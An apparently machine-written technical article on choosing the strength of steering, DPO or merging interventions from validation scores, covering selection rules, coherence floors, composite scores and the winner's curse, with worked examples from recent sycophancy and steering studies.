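# Choosing how strongly to steer, edit or regularize a model when a validation score decides

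## What intervention strength is and how it is usually chosen

Intervention strength is the number that sets how far a method moves a model from its unmodified behaviour. Most methods for changing a language model's behaviour have such a number. Useful values lie between those too weak to have a noticeable effect and those so strong that the model stops producing sentences. Developers usually choose a value by trying several, scoring the model at each on examples not used to build the change, and keeping the one with the best score.

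Suppose a company wants its chatbot to flatter people less. An engineer computes a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model runs) that separates flattering answers from frank ones. The engineer adds this vector at five strengths and asks the chatbot the same 50 held-out questions each time. Without steering, 34 of the 50 answers are flattering. At strengths 1 to 5, the counts are 29, 22, 17, 15 and 19. The engineer keeps strength 4 because it has the lowest count.

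The goal is what the company wants from the chatbot in use, whether or not anybody measures it, and the score is the count out of fifty. Much of the difficulty in choosing a strength comes from treating the score as the goal.

Researchers work in much the same way. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two open models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's opinion whether or not it is right. They tried each steering vector at nine strengths, including zero, then used half of the questions to pick one strength and the other half to measure the result. At the chosen strengths, a vector built specifically for sycophancy cut the share of agreeing answers by 8.9 percentage points from 59.7% on Gemma and by 20.9 points from 84% on Qwen.

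### What the number scales

In activation steering the number multiplies a vector. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation as replacing the activation h at some layer with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α (alpha) is the strength. At α = 0 the model runs as usual, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its beta, a coefficient in the training loss, sets what Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, describe as a trade-off between fitting those pairs and staying close to the starting model, with a smaller beta meaning a stronger change. Many debiasing methods add a penalty to the training loss when the model leans on an attribute such as sex or dialect, and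 the strength is the weight on that penalty. Weight editing changes the model's parameters directly: in the simplest kind of model merging, which Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, uses as a baseline, a developer takes the difference between fine-tuned and original weights and adds λ (lambda) times that difference to the original.

These numbers do not share a scale, even within one method, so the values alone don't show which intervention is stronger. Kelkar and colleagues scale their vectors to length one and settle on an alpha of 2000 on Gemma and 200 on Qwen, whose activations are smaller. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, express alpha in standard deviations of the activations along the vector and never go beyond 3.

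KL divergence gives a common measure of how far the outputs have moved. It compares two probability distributions, here the changed model's outputs P and the original model's outputs Q, by averaging the logarithm of their ratio over the changed model's outputs:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence between identical models is zero. If the original answers "yes" half the time and the changed model answers "yes" 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02. If the changed model answers "yes" 90% of the time, it is about 0.37. Measuring the divergence is worthwhile because the strength setting can be a misleading guide to how much the model changed. With the learning rate fixed, Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that a DPO-trained model hardly moves at very small beta, moves furthest at some intermediate value, and moves less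 again as beta grows. The DPO loss permits larger changes at smaller beta, but a particular training run may not reach them.

### The data and the search

Developers build the intervention from training data, choose settings such as strength on a held-out validation set, and use a separate held-out test set once, after making every choice, to estimate how the finished model performs. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), which steers models toward the values of particular countries, uses 180 examples to build a preliminary steering vector and 120 others to choose alpha. Neither step uses the test set. The score is the distance between the steered model's answers and the country's position in the World Values Survey, so overshooting that position worsens the score as much as falling short by the same amount.

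Grid search means trying every value on a fixed list. *Change Partners at Every Layer* (2026), a paper on model merging, first tries six scales between 0.1 and 1.5 and picks the one with the highest validation score, choosing the smaller scale in a tie. If that scale is the smallest or largest on the list, the search adds values beyond it, up to a limit of 4.0. For one merging method, 23 runs ended at that limit, so a larger scale might have scored better.

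Developers keep a separate test set because the best-scoring setting in any search scores well partly by luck. Kelkar and colleagues split their questions for this reason, saying that choosing alpha on the test data "would inflate the results". To keep the comparison fair, Xia sweeps λ for rival merging methods and reports each one's best score, so any inflation favours those methods.

### Why strength has no correct value of its own

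Intervention strength sets a trade-off between the change engineers want and everything else the model does, so two engineers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about which strength to use. If they disagreed about the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in training, they could train with both values and see which reaches the lower loss, because the objective has already been chosen.

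Buchan (2026) reports numbers for such a trade-off in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*. Buchan steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from agreement and tracked how often it still agreed with two kinds of statement: opinions on which the unsteered model would endorse both sides (cats are better than dogs, dogs are better than cats), and plain facts, such as that the Earth is round. At α = 1 the model agreed with the opinions 33% of the time and with the facts 78% of the time. At α = 2 the figures were 9% and 72%. Going from 1 to 2 therefore reduces agreement with the opinions by 24 points and agreement with the facts by 6. The weaker setting is better if a point lost on the facts matters more than four times as much as a point removed on the opinions, and the stronger setting is better if it matters less. Further measurement of these two rates can't determine that weighting. A score that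 counts only agreement with the opinions gives the loss on facts no weight, so selecting by it leads to α = 2.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found a similar trade-off in theory. They proved that in a simplified language model, the probability of the steered concept always rises with alpha, while cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, increases with the square of alpha near zero. A score that measured only the effect would therefore always favor a larger alpha, and one that measured only prediction would select α = 0, which is no steering. To select a value in between, a score has to combine the two and set how much loss in prediction is acceptable for a given gain in effect. The researchers found the same rise in cross-entropy on both sides of zero in eleven real models. They call the choice of alpha in current practice "largely heuristic".

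In some experiments, the effect does not keep growing with strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tests strengths from 1 to 20 and finds that for most personas the wanted trait peaks at a low or moderate strength and then declines. The coherence of the answers falls throughout, even before the peak, so the peak does not give alpha a natural best value, and a developer who stops there has still decided how much coherence to give up.

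For penalties, optimization theory gives this argument a general form. *Efficient and Sparse Neural Networks by Pruning Weights* (2020) treats a network's prediction error and the penalty on its weights as two separate objectives, balanced by a coefficient. Any coefficient strictly between zero and one leads, at the optimum, to a point on the Pareto front, where improving one objective means worsening the other. All of these coefficients are therefore mathematically defensible, and the paper leaves the choice to the developer's preference. The front sometimes has a sharp knee, a point after which further improvement in one objective suddenly requires a much larger sacrifice in the other. People with quite different priorities can then choose nearly the same strength, so how they weigh the two objectives matters much less.

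Choosing a learning rate can also involve a trade-off. Mahadik and colleagues tuned DPO on a 4-billion-parameter model and found that the best learning rate for a group of fixed capability tests was five times the best one for judged chat quality. An ordinary setting like this starts to raise the problem once people care about several things that the training loss does not capture, whereas intervention strength always raises it because it directly controls a trade-off.

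In practice the validation score determines how gains are weighed against losses, often without anyone having decided that it should. In the flattery case, the fifty questions did not measure whether answers were correct, or kind to a customer with bad news, so the engineer ignored any loss in either without choosing to. Kelkar and colleagues flagged strengths at which steering broke the model, but did not use the flag when selecting a strength. With one of their vectors, for the role of a pacifist, Qwen gave repetitive non-answers to all 16 factual probes at +500. They noticed this and left the vector out of the main comparison.

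### Two different errors

Sampling error in selection means choosing a worse strength, or overstating how well the chosen one works, because the validation set is a finite sample. In the flattery case, a count near 15 out of fifty has a standard error of about 3, so strengths 3 and 4, with counts of 17 and 15, could easily swap ranks on another fifty questions. The winning count also tends to be better than the strength's true rate would predict. Suppose the true flattery rate were 30% at all five strengths, and the engineer scored each on its own fifty questions. The lowest of the five counts would average about 11, so the engineer would report about 22% flattery instead of 30%. Real validation sets can be even smaller. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) selects its steering settings on 30 synthetic examples.

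The score-goal gap is a difference between what the score rewards and what the goal requires, one that would remain even with unlimited validation data. Suppose the fifty questions test whether the chatbot agrees with the user's opinions, but the company's customers are complaining about gushing compliments. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that steering a model's sycophantic agreement does not change its praise. The engineer could therefore choose the strength with the best score without reducing the compliments.

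Yang and colleagues ran into both errors in the same experiments. They added a sycophancy vector to three open models and measured the result with 300 multiple-choice items and with 20 open-ended prompts, whose answers a second language model graded from 0 to 100. On Tülu 3, strengths of −1, −2 and −3 lowered graded sycophancy from 21.5 without steering to 14.8, 15.5 and 16.2. The standard errors on those changes run from 2.5 to 3.3, which is too large to rank the three strengths, though more prompts might make a ranking possible.

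SmolLM3, a smaller model, showed a different failure. A strength of +3, which should have made the model more sycophantic, lowered its average probability of choosing the sycophantic option from 0.83 to 0.65. On the open-ended prompts, graded sycophancy at the same strength rose from 23.0 to 49.5. Yang and colleagues traced the contradiction to the answer letters. Steering pushed the model toward one letter, regardless of which option matched the user's view. Testing more items in that format would have reduced the error bar without correcting the result.

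The two errors therefore need separate treatment. More validation data of the same kind reduces sampling error but not the gap between the score and the goal. Searching harder can even widen that gap, an effect often discussed as Goodhart's law. Closing the gap requires changing the score, for example from overall accuracy to worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group the model handles worst) when the goal is that no group does badly.

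### The order of the job

The first task is to write down the selection rule, the procedure that turns validation measurements into one chosen strength. This rule determines how to weigh effect against damage. A developer who writes it after seeing the results can always find a rule that favours the strength they prefer. For steering, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest maximizing the presence of the wanted concept while keeping the loss in cross-entropy below a set threshold.

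After writing down the rule, the developer decides how many strengths to try and how many examples to score at each. The rule has to come first because it determines which differences the data must be able to detect. The developer then checks the score against the goal by reading answers at the leading strengths and measuring what the score left out. If the check fails, the developer can rewrite the rule and repeat the search because the test set is still unused.

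The last step is to test the chosen strength on questions that were not used to choose it. Even careful work can fail to keep the two sets of questions separate. Kelkar and colleagues separated tuning from test questions within each random split, but they chose each final strength by taking the value that won most often across five splits. As a result, 12% to 15% of the questions in each test set had also been used to tune the strength in another split. They disclose the overlap but have not measured its effect on their results.

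## Writing the rule that picks the strength

Two reasonable selection rules can pick very different strengths from the same validation measurements. Suppose an engineer steers a chatbot toward frankness at strengths 0 to 5. A second language model grades the answers from 0 to 100, separately for how clearly they show frankness and for coherence. The results below are invented, and the last column is the harmonic mean of the two grades, an average that stays close to the lower one.

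| Strength | Trait | Coherence | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 95 | 33.0 |
| 1 | 45 | 93 | 60.7 |
| 2 | 65 | 88 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 72 | 76 | 73.9 |
| 4 | 84 | 62 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 40.0 |

Researchers have used every kind of rule in the next table. On the engineer's results, these rules lead to four different strengths.

| Selection rule | Strength |
|---|---|
| Highest trait score | 4 |
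| Highest trait score with coherence of at least 75 | 3 |
| Highest trait score with coherence of at least 80 | 2 |
| Highest harmonic mean of trait and coherence | 2 |
| Trait score closest to a desired level of 50 | 1 |
| Smallest strength with a trait score of at least 60 | 2 |
| Largest strength before answers turn repetitive, if that happens at 5 | 4 |

The engineer has only one set of data, so choosing among these rules means choosing a goal. Even the seemingly minor change of raising the coherence floor from 75 to 80 lowers frankness by 7 points and raises coherence by 12.

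### Taking the highest score

The simplest rule is to pick the strength with the largest effect. This makes sense only if damage doesn't matter or also lowers the target score. In the example, the answers at strength 5 are so garbled that the trait score falls, so the rule rejects that strength. But it picks strength 4, which has the highest trait score, even though coherence there is only 62.

Kelkar and colleagues used nearly this rule to tune their sycophancy vectors, with one correction. They picked the nonzero strength at which the sycophancy score differed most, in the expected direction, from the average score for ten random vectors at the same strength. Any strong push on the activations changes the answers somewhat, and the comparison removes this general effect. It also helps avoid strengths that break the model, because a broken model answers near chance under any vector, which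 shrinks the difference.

A variant used in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) takes the largest strength in the region where performance is still increasing. In the example that is also 4, but a single noisy score can make this rule stop too early. If strength 3 had scored 64 instead of 72, the rule would have stopped at 2, while the highest-score rule would still have selected 4. The highest-score rule has the opposite weakness, because it will select an isolated spike. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark that fixes one operating point per steering method before stress-testing it, warns that some methods respond unevenly to strength and produce isolated peaks that are not reliable operating points.

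### Putting a floor under quality

A developer can pick the highest-scoring strength among those that pass a quality test. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, did this for 36 writing preferences, including rhyme and bullet points. They tried strengths 1 to 5 at each of two layers and graded the answers to five questions. Among the combinations of layer and strength with average coherence of at least 75, they kept the one with the highest average trait score, then searched around it in steps of 0.1. The search stopped early if a combination reached a trait score of 90 with enough coherence, so in those cases it may have missed a better one.

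A coherence floor rules out every strength that scores below it, but differences in coherence above it don't affect the choice. With a floor of 75, a strength with coherence of 76 qualifies and one with 74 doesn't, although few readers could tell their answers apart. A floor on the average can also hide bad answers. Five answers with coherence of 95, 95, 95, 95 and 0 average 76, so a strength that produces gibberish one time in five would pass.

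Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, set limits on two kinds of damage. Their method, LocUS, steers only a few of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. They applied it to toxicity, positive sentiment and sycophancy, and for each chose the strength that reduced the target most while meeting two conditions:

- Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is at least 99% of the unsteered model's.
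- Perplexity on the openings of Wikipedia articles is at most twice the unsteered model's. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so doubling it on a passage adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the cross-entropy.

This kind of rule does not reward staying well inside a limit, so it often selects a strength close to a limit. On the model deepseek-7b, LocUS cut the sycophancy score from 57.0 to 14.9 out of 100 and left accuracy on the MMLU exam almost unchanged, at 0.513 against 0.514. Perplexity rose from 10.7 to 20.4, just under the limit of 21.4. Tallini and colleagues acknowledge that as strength grows, LocUS preserves exam accuracy but loses fluency.

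### Combining the scores into one

A composite score lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on another. The harmonic mean of two scores a and b is 2ab/(a + b). For small changes, one extra point of a raises the mean as much as (b/a)² extra points of b. At strength 1 in the example, where the trait score is 45 and coherence is 93, one point of trait raises it as much as about 4.3 points of coherence. At strength 3, the figure is about 1.1. A developer who uses the harmonic mean accepts this changing trade-off, usually without having examined it.

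Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, used the harmonic mean of three scores to compare ways of making a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. A language-model judge gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporated the concept, how well it related to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The benchmark has four steering tasks, one for each of two layers in each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per task. For each concept, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions from a standard collection and generated a reply to each at 14 strengths, for a total of 70,000 replies per steering method and task.

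They then chose a strength separately for every concept and method. They used five of the ten instructions to make this choice and the other five to compute the reported score.

The benchmark takes the harmonic mean of the scores for each reply and then averages the results, which is stricter than averaging first. Suppose one reply scores 2 for concept but 0 for fluency because it is unreadable, and another scores 2 for fluency but 0 for concept because it never mentions it. Averaging first gives 1 for both concept and fluency, so their harmonic mean is also 1. Taking the harmonic mean for each reply gives 0 both times, so the average is 0. An unsteered model that never mentions the concept also scores 0, so leaving it unsteered can't count as a good answer.

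These are the average scores across the tasks, out of a possible 2:

| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a small change to activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all weights (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns a vector for both detecting and steering | 0.543 |
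| DiffMean | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Uses a feature found without labels | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Uses the SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 |
| LAT | Finds the main direction among paired differences | 0.127 |
| PCA | Finds the main direction among positive examples | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Uses a trained classifier's direction | 0.098 |
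| Supervised steering vector | Learns a vector from example replies | 0.026 |

Prompting and fine-tuning had no strength to tune, yet they outperformed the steering methods, each of which was tuned over 14 strengths for each concept.

As strength rose, the instruction score fell for every method. The concept score rose and then fell in the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising in the later ones. In those later layers, a rule based on the concept score alone would therefore tend to pick the strongest settings, despite the drop in the instruction score.

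*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the poor results reported for sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features, and argues that they can beat simple baselines. It still uses the same composite score to choose a strength for each feature, testing 20 strengths on 20 instructions.

### Aiming for a level

Sometimes the goal is a particular amount of a trait. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* places models and countries on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. It selects

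α* = the α between 0 and 0.6 that minimizes ‖c(α) − c_human‖

where c(α) is the steered model's position and c_human is the country's position in the World Values Survey. When the researchers combined steering with a detailed country prompt on Qwen, the rule gave 0.15 for Denmark and 0.35 for India. The distance to Denmark fell from 2.08 to 0.48 and the distance to India from 3.59 to 0.63.

This rule penalizes overshooting, but it can't correct a vector that points the wrong way. Changing α moves the model along a single curve, and the rule finds the point on that curve nearest to the target. For Llama and India, the best strength, 0.54, only reduced the distance to the target from 2.45 to 1.86.

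The rule also assumes that the right level is known. Here it is a national average from a survey, which ignores differences within the country, as the paper acknowledges. No survey records how frank a chatbot should be, so an engineer who wants to use this kind of rule for frankness would first have to collect answers at several levels and ask users which they prefer.

### Stopping early or going to the edge

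In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) tested whether a model takes back a wrong answer when steering makes it represent that answer as false. Using ten examples, they searched by hand for the smallest effective strength that kept the text natural, and chose values from 1.2 to 2.5 for three models. With those settings, the models took back their answers more than 70% of the time.

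In their examples of excessive steering, Olmo2-7B often produced "Nope" or "notwithstanding" directly after its answer at twice the chosen strength. A grader looking only for retractions could count a sudden "Nope" as a success, so a higher score could be misleading. Taking the smallest effective strength avoids many such cases, and it suits an experiment that only needs to establish a cause. Its weakness is that the result depends on the minimum score that counts as effective. In the opening example, requiring a trait score of 40 gives strength 1, 60 gives 2 and 70 gives 3.

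Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, instead used the largest strength that did not cause repetition. They wanted to make reasoning models adopt a chosen strategy, such as backtracking. For each validation sample, they started at strength 15 and lowered it one step at a time until the output stopped repeating. They used the average of the resulting strengths on the test set.

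This procedure sets the strength without measuring the effect. It assumes that a higher strength is better until the text breaks down, and that repetition is the first serious sign of breakdown. Averaging across samples can also make the strength too high for many of them. If half the samples start repeating above a strength of 12 and the other half above 6, the average is 9, which is too strong for the second half. To avoid repetition on nearly all inputs, a developer would use a low percentile of these limits.

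Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose using the breaking point only as the upper end of the search. They would first find the strength at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or no longer depends on the prompt, then apply their limit on cross-entropy.

### Zero, ties and empty results

A rule also has to specify which strengths are candidates, and zero should be one of them. Tallini and colleagues searched from 0.25 to 4. For sycophancy on Llama-8B, no strength of their method or the standard one made much difference, but the rule still had to pick a nonzero strength. It chose 3 for LocUS, which gave a sycophancy score of 83.8, against 80.9 for the unsteered model, and raised perplexity from 9.4 to 11.4. If the candidates had included zero and the rule had preferred smaller values in near-ties, it would probably have chosen zero.

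In the opening example, strengths 2 and 3 differ by less than a point on the harmonic mean, so the tie-breaker may decide the outcome. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) breaks ties by preferring fewer unintended changes, then less frequent intervention, then smaller average strength. FaithSteer-BENCH also states a preference but applies it only to near-ties, so that it cannot override the main rule.

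A floor can also rule out every candidate strength. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports AxBench results under increasingly strict floors on the judge's fluency and instruction ratings. When a concept has no acceptable strength for one method, the paper drops that concept for every method to keep the comparison fair. As the floor rose from 1.4 to 1.5, the reported gain for steering with PCA increased from 96% to 119% because the stricter floor removed concepts that PCA handled badly, not because PCA improved. For a developer with one model to ship, it is safer to set the strength to zero if no candidate passes.

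Tallini and colleagues may also have found no strength that met their limit. On Llama-8B's sentiment task, a rival method called ITI lowered MMLU accuracy from 0.649 without steering to 0.614, a loss of 5% under a rule that permits 1%. The lowest strength they tried for ITI was 5, which may have been too high.

The last detail to specify is what each chosen strength applies to. AxBench allows a separate strength for each concept, the cultural-values study allows one for each model and country, and FaithSteer-BENCH allows only one for each method. A score obtained by tuning each concept separately is a poor predictor of how a product will perform at a single strength.

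### Harms the rule does not count

A harm that the rule does not measure has no effect on the choice of strength unless it lowers one of the scores the rule uses. For example, AxBench's instruction score measures whether a reply relates to the instruction, so a fluent reply on the right subject can get full marks even if every fact in it is wrong.

A short rule can miss many side effects. The evaluation suite in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) has one metric for the wanted effect and eleven for side effects, which cover language quality, task performance, and safety and reliability. LocUS's two limits cover part of that range. Tallini and colleagues note that they did not test open-ended reasoning, or whether a model steered away from toxicity can still discuss particular demographic groups.

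In the cultural-values study, the rule picked the strength using only distance on the map. Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 60.8% to 53.0% under one combination of steering and prompting. The detailed prompt alone lowered it to 56.2%, and the rule did not account for the further drop. The map position is also an average over family, workplace and legal scenarios. In one test on Qwen, steering moved the workplace and legal answers in opposite directions, and the two shifts partly cancelled out. A model can therefore move closer to a country's average overall while moving away from it in one of these areas.

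The validation score also omits conditions that nobody tested. Subbiah and colleagues tuned each vector alone, requiring coherence of at least 75. When they combined two vectors at those strengths, average coherence on Qwen fell to between 37 and 48, depending on the combination method.

No rule can cover every harm, and a rule with fifteen limits may reject every strength. A developer can still list the omitted harms next to the rule and note which of them someone will check at the selected strength.

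### Where floors and weights come from

Researchers sometimes copy a floor from an earlier paper out of habit, which can determine the strength by accident. Subbiah and colleagues report that earlier work with the same coherence grade generally used a floor of 50, and they chose 75 to exclude repetitive or incoherent text more reliably. In the opening example, a floor of 50 gives strength 4 and a floor of 75 gives strength 3.

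The same percentage of the maximum score can also mean different things on different scales. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* treats 1.7 out of 2 as equivalent to 85 out of 100, since both are 85% of the maximum. But if the only grades are 0, 1 and 2, an average of 1.7 requires at least 70% of replies to receive the top grade. On a 100-point scale, a model could average 85 without any reply receiving the top grade.

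LocUS sets its limits relative to the unsteered model, so the same limits can be used for models that start from different levels. One limit permits only a 1% loss, while the other lets perplexity double. The looser limit affects the comparison with the standard method, which steers whole layers. Across three models and three tasks, test perplexity at LocUS's selected strength was more than 1.5 times the unsteered value in five of the nine cases, while the standard method's never reached 1.2 times. A perplexity limit of 1.5 times the unsteered value would have forced LocUS to use weaker strengths in about half the comparisons without affecting the standard method. LocUS might still have won, but by a smaller margin.

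Weights raise a different problem, because no weighting can select certain strengths. If the engineer replaces the floor with a weighted average of trait and coherence, a trait weight below about 58% selects strength 2 or weaker, and a higher one selects strength 4. No weighting selects strength 3, because its coherence of 76 is below the straight line between the results for strengths 2 and 4. At strength 3's trait score of 72, that line has a coherence of about 78. A coherence floor of 75 does select strength 3. When a small change of weight causes a large jump in strength, this is probably the reason.

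The most reliable way to set a floor is to read answers that score above and below it. If people find answers graded 70 usable, a floor of 75 gives up some of the effect unnecessarily. For weights, the engineer can decide how many points of coherence a point of frankness is worth and check that the composite implies a similar ratio. The engineer can also try the rule on an invented table like the one above. If it picks a strength the engineer dislikes, that reveals a fault in the rule before it is applied to real results.

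### Fixing the rule before the sweep

The example shows how much freedom an engineer has when choosing the coherence floor after seeing the table. Any floor up to 62 gives strength 4, a floor from 63 to 76 gives 3, and one from 77 to 88 gives 2. An engineer who likes strength 3 can announce a floor of 70 and sound principled. The engineer may not notice doing this, since a floor that gives an appealing result tends to look reasonable.

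When a study compares methods, whoever sets the floor may also be tempted to choose one that improves their own method's ranking. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* found that floors stricter than 1.2 on AxBench lowered performance sharply, especially for the methods with the strongest steering effects. Someone could therefore favor a gentle method by setting a high floor, or a forceful one by setting none. The paper applies no floor in its main AxBench results and also reports figures at several floors, so readers can judge how much the choice matters.

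People often can't state a sensible trade-off before they have seen a curve, but that curve doesn't have to come from the data used to select the strength. Before the sweep, an engineer doesn't know what text with a coherence score of 76 reads like, or whether giving up two more points would double the effect. If the curve bends sharply, it would be foolish to ignore the bend because of a number chosen without that knowledge.

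The engineer can set aside some questions as a pilot. With 300 questions, 60 might go to the pilot, 140 to validation and 100 to the final test. The engineer runs every strength on the pilot questions, plots the results, reads the answers and debates them with colleagues. Together they write down the complete rule, including the candidates, the floor or weights, the tie-breaker and what happens if nothing passes. They then repeat the sweep on the validation questions and accept whatever strength the rule selects.

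Suppose the opening table came from the pilot. The team reads the answers at strength 3, finds them hard to follow and sets the floor at 80. On the validation questions, coherence at strength 3 is 81, so the rule still selects strength 3. The team can accept that, or it can decide that the floor was wrong, treat the validation questions as a second pilot and find new ones for the selection. If it quietly raised the floor to 82 and kept the same questions, it would be setting the rule after seeing the scores used for the selection, which the pilot was meant to prevent.

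The shutdown-steering study on Qwen3.5-0.8B follows a similar order. It compares 160 configurations on training data, including several limits on how much damage to tolerate, and freezes the chosen policy before the validation and held-out evaluations. A pilot leaves fewer questions for the main sweep, and many sweeps are already small. AxBench selected strengths on five prompts, as did Subbiah and colleagues.

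## How many strengths to try and how much data to use

AxBench chose each strength from 14 candidates using five prompts. With so little data, the winning score is usually higher than the same strength would get on new prompts. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Its size depends on the number of strengths, the number of prompts, and how much scores vary between prompts.

### Deriving the winner's curse

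Suppose K strengths are equally good, with the same true average score μ, and an engineer scores each of them on its own n prompts. If scores vary from prompt to prompt with standard deviation σ, the average of n scores has a standard error of

e = σ/√n

The measured score of a strength is then roughly μ + eZ, where Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The engineer keeps the strength with the highest measured score. Since μ and e are the same for all of them, this is the strength with the highest Z, and its measured score averages

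μ + e × κ(K)

where κ(K) is the expected maximum of K independent standard normals. The true score of that strength is still μ, so the engineer's report is too high by e × κ(K) on average.

The value of κ is 0.56 for two strengths, 1.16 for five, 1.70 for 14, 2.01 for 28 and 2.54 for 110. A common approximation, √(2 ln K), is accurate only for very large K. For 14 strengths it gives 2.30, about a third too high.

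If scores run from 0 to 2, as in AxBench, and have a standard deviation of 0.6 across prompts, the standard error e is 0.27 with five prompts. The highest score among 14 equally good strengths will then be too high by about 0.46 on average. With 200 prompts, e is 0.04 and the overstatement is 0.07. AxBench keeps this overstatement out of its published scores by computing them on five prompts that weren't used to choose the strength.

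Adding prompts helps more than removing strengths. Quadrupling the prompts halves the bias, while doubling the strengths from 14 to 28 raises it by only 18%. But if the number of replies is fixed, using more prompts means testing fewer strengths. With 70 replies, an engineer could score 14 strengths on five prompts or seven strengths on ten, and the second plan lowers the bias from 0.46 to 0.26. If the score changes smoothly with strength, little is lost by testing fewer strengths.

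### Using the same prompts for every strength

In the derivation, each strength was scored on its own prompts, so the random errors in the scores were independent. When all strengths are scored on the same prompts, they partly share these errors, because an easy prompt raises every score.

If scores at any two strengths have a correlation of ρ across prompts, a share ρ of the variance is common to all strengths and a share 1 − ρ is specific to each. The common part moves all K scores up or down together and can't affect which is highest. Only the specific part feeds the winner's curse, and its standard error is e√(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, this multiplies the bias by √0.2, or about 0.45:

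| Prompts | Bias, separate prompts | Bias, same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Using the same prompts also makes it easier to tell two strengths apart, because the standard error of the difference between them falls from e√2 to e√(2(1 − ρ)). Suppose a difference of 0.1 matters to the engineer, so the standard error should be 0.05. The engineer needs 288 prompts per strength when testing each strength on different prompts, but only 58 when testing them all on the same prompts, if the correlation ρ is 0.8. A small pilot is enough to estimate σ and ρ. The correlation is likely to be high between neighbouring strengths, which often produce similar answers, and lower between a mild strength and one close to breakdown.

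This doesn't make the winner's score more accurate. If the prompts happen to be easy, all the scores are too high. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, proved a similar result for cross-validation, a procedure in which each part of the data takes a turn as the validation set. In the simple setting he studied, the largest part of the error doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels when a researcher compares two models. With enough data, cross-validation therefore reliably picks the better model, but it gives almost no information about how well that model will perform.

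### Inflated reports and bad choices

When all the strengths are equally good, the only harm in picking the one that scored highest by chance is that its validation score overstates how well it works. Scoring that strength on fresh prompts removes the bias.

If the strengths differ in how well they work, noise in the validation score can also lead the engineer to choose a worse one. A fresh test set gives an unbiased score for the chosen strength, which may be disappointing, but it won't show which strength would have been better unless the engineer tests the others too. Choosing among them by their test scores would again let noise affect the choice.

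Suppose two strengths have true mean scores of 1.2 and 1.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 across prompts. An engineer who scores them on separate sets of five prompts picks the worse one about 30% of the time. If the engineer uses the same five prompts for both, and the two strengths' scores have a correlation of 0.8, this falls to 12%.

The average loss from such mistakes is limited, because they are common only when the two strengths perform similarly and picking the worse one loses little. Larger losses are rare. With separate sets of five prompts, the expected loss from choosing between two strengths is never more than about 0.06, whatever the gap in their performance. The expected inflation of the winner's score can reach 0.15, so a badly inflated score doesn't imply an equally bad choice.

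A fresh test set removes the bias only if the engineer uses it to score real answers. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied evaluations that use a predictive model to estimate the outcomes instead. They simulated assigning refugees to cities so that no policy could beat random assignment, and this kind of evaluation still reported employment gains of about 60%. Splitting the data doesn't solve the problem, because the model can make the same systematic errors on both halves. It is safe to compare a few treatments by their average measured outcomes when everyone in a group gets the same treatment, as with a grid of fixed strengths. The problem does arise when an engineer trains a model to predict the best strength for each prompt, then uses its predictions to estimate the benefit.

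### A guarantee for every strength at once

The winner's curse formula gives an average, but an engineer may want a limit on the error that holds with high probability. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of n independent scores misses the true value by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). With K strengths, the chance that at least one of them misses by that much is at most K times as large. Setting this total equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

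ε = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n))

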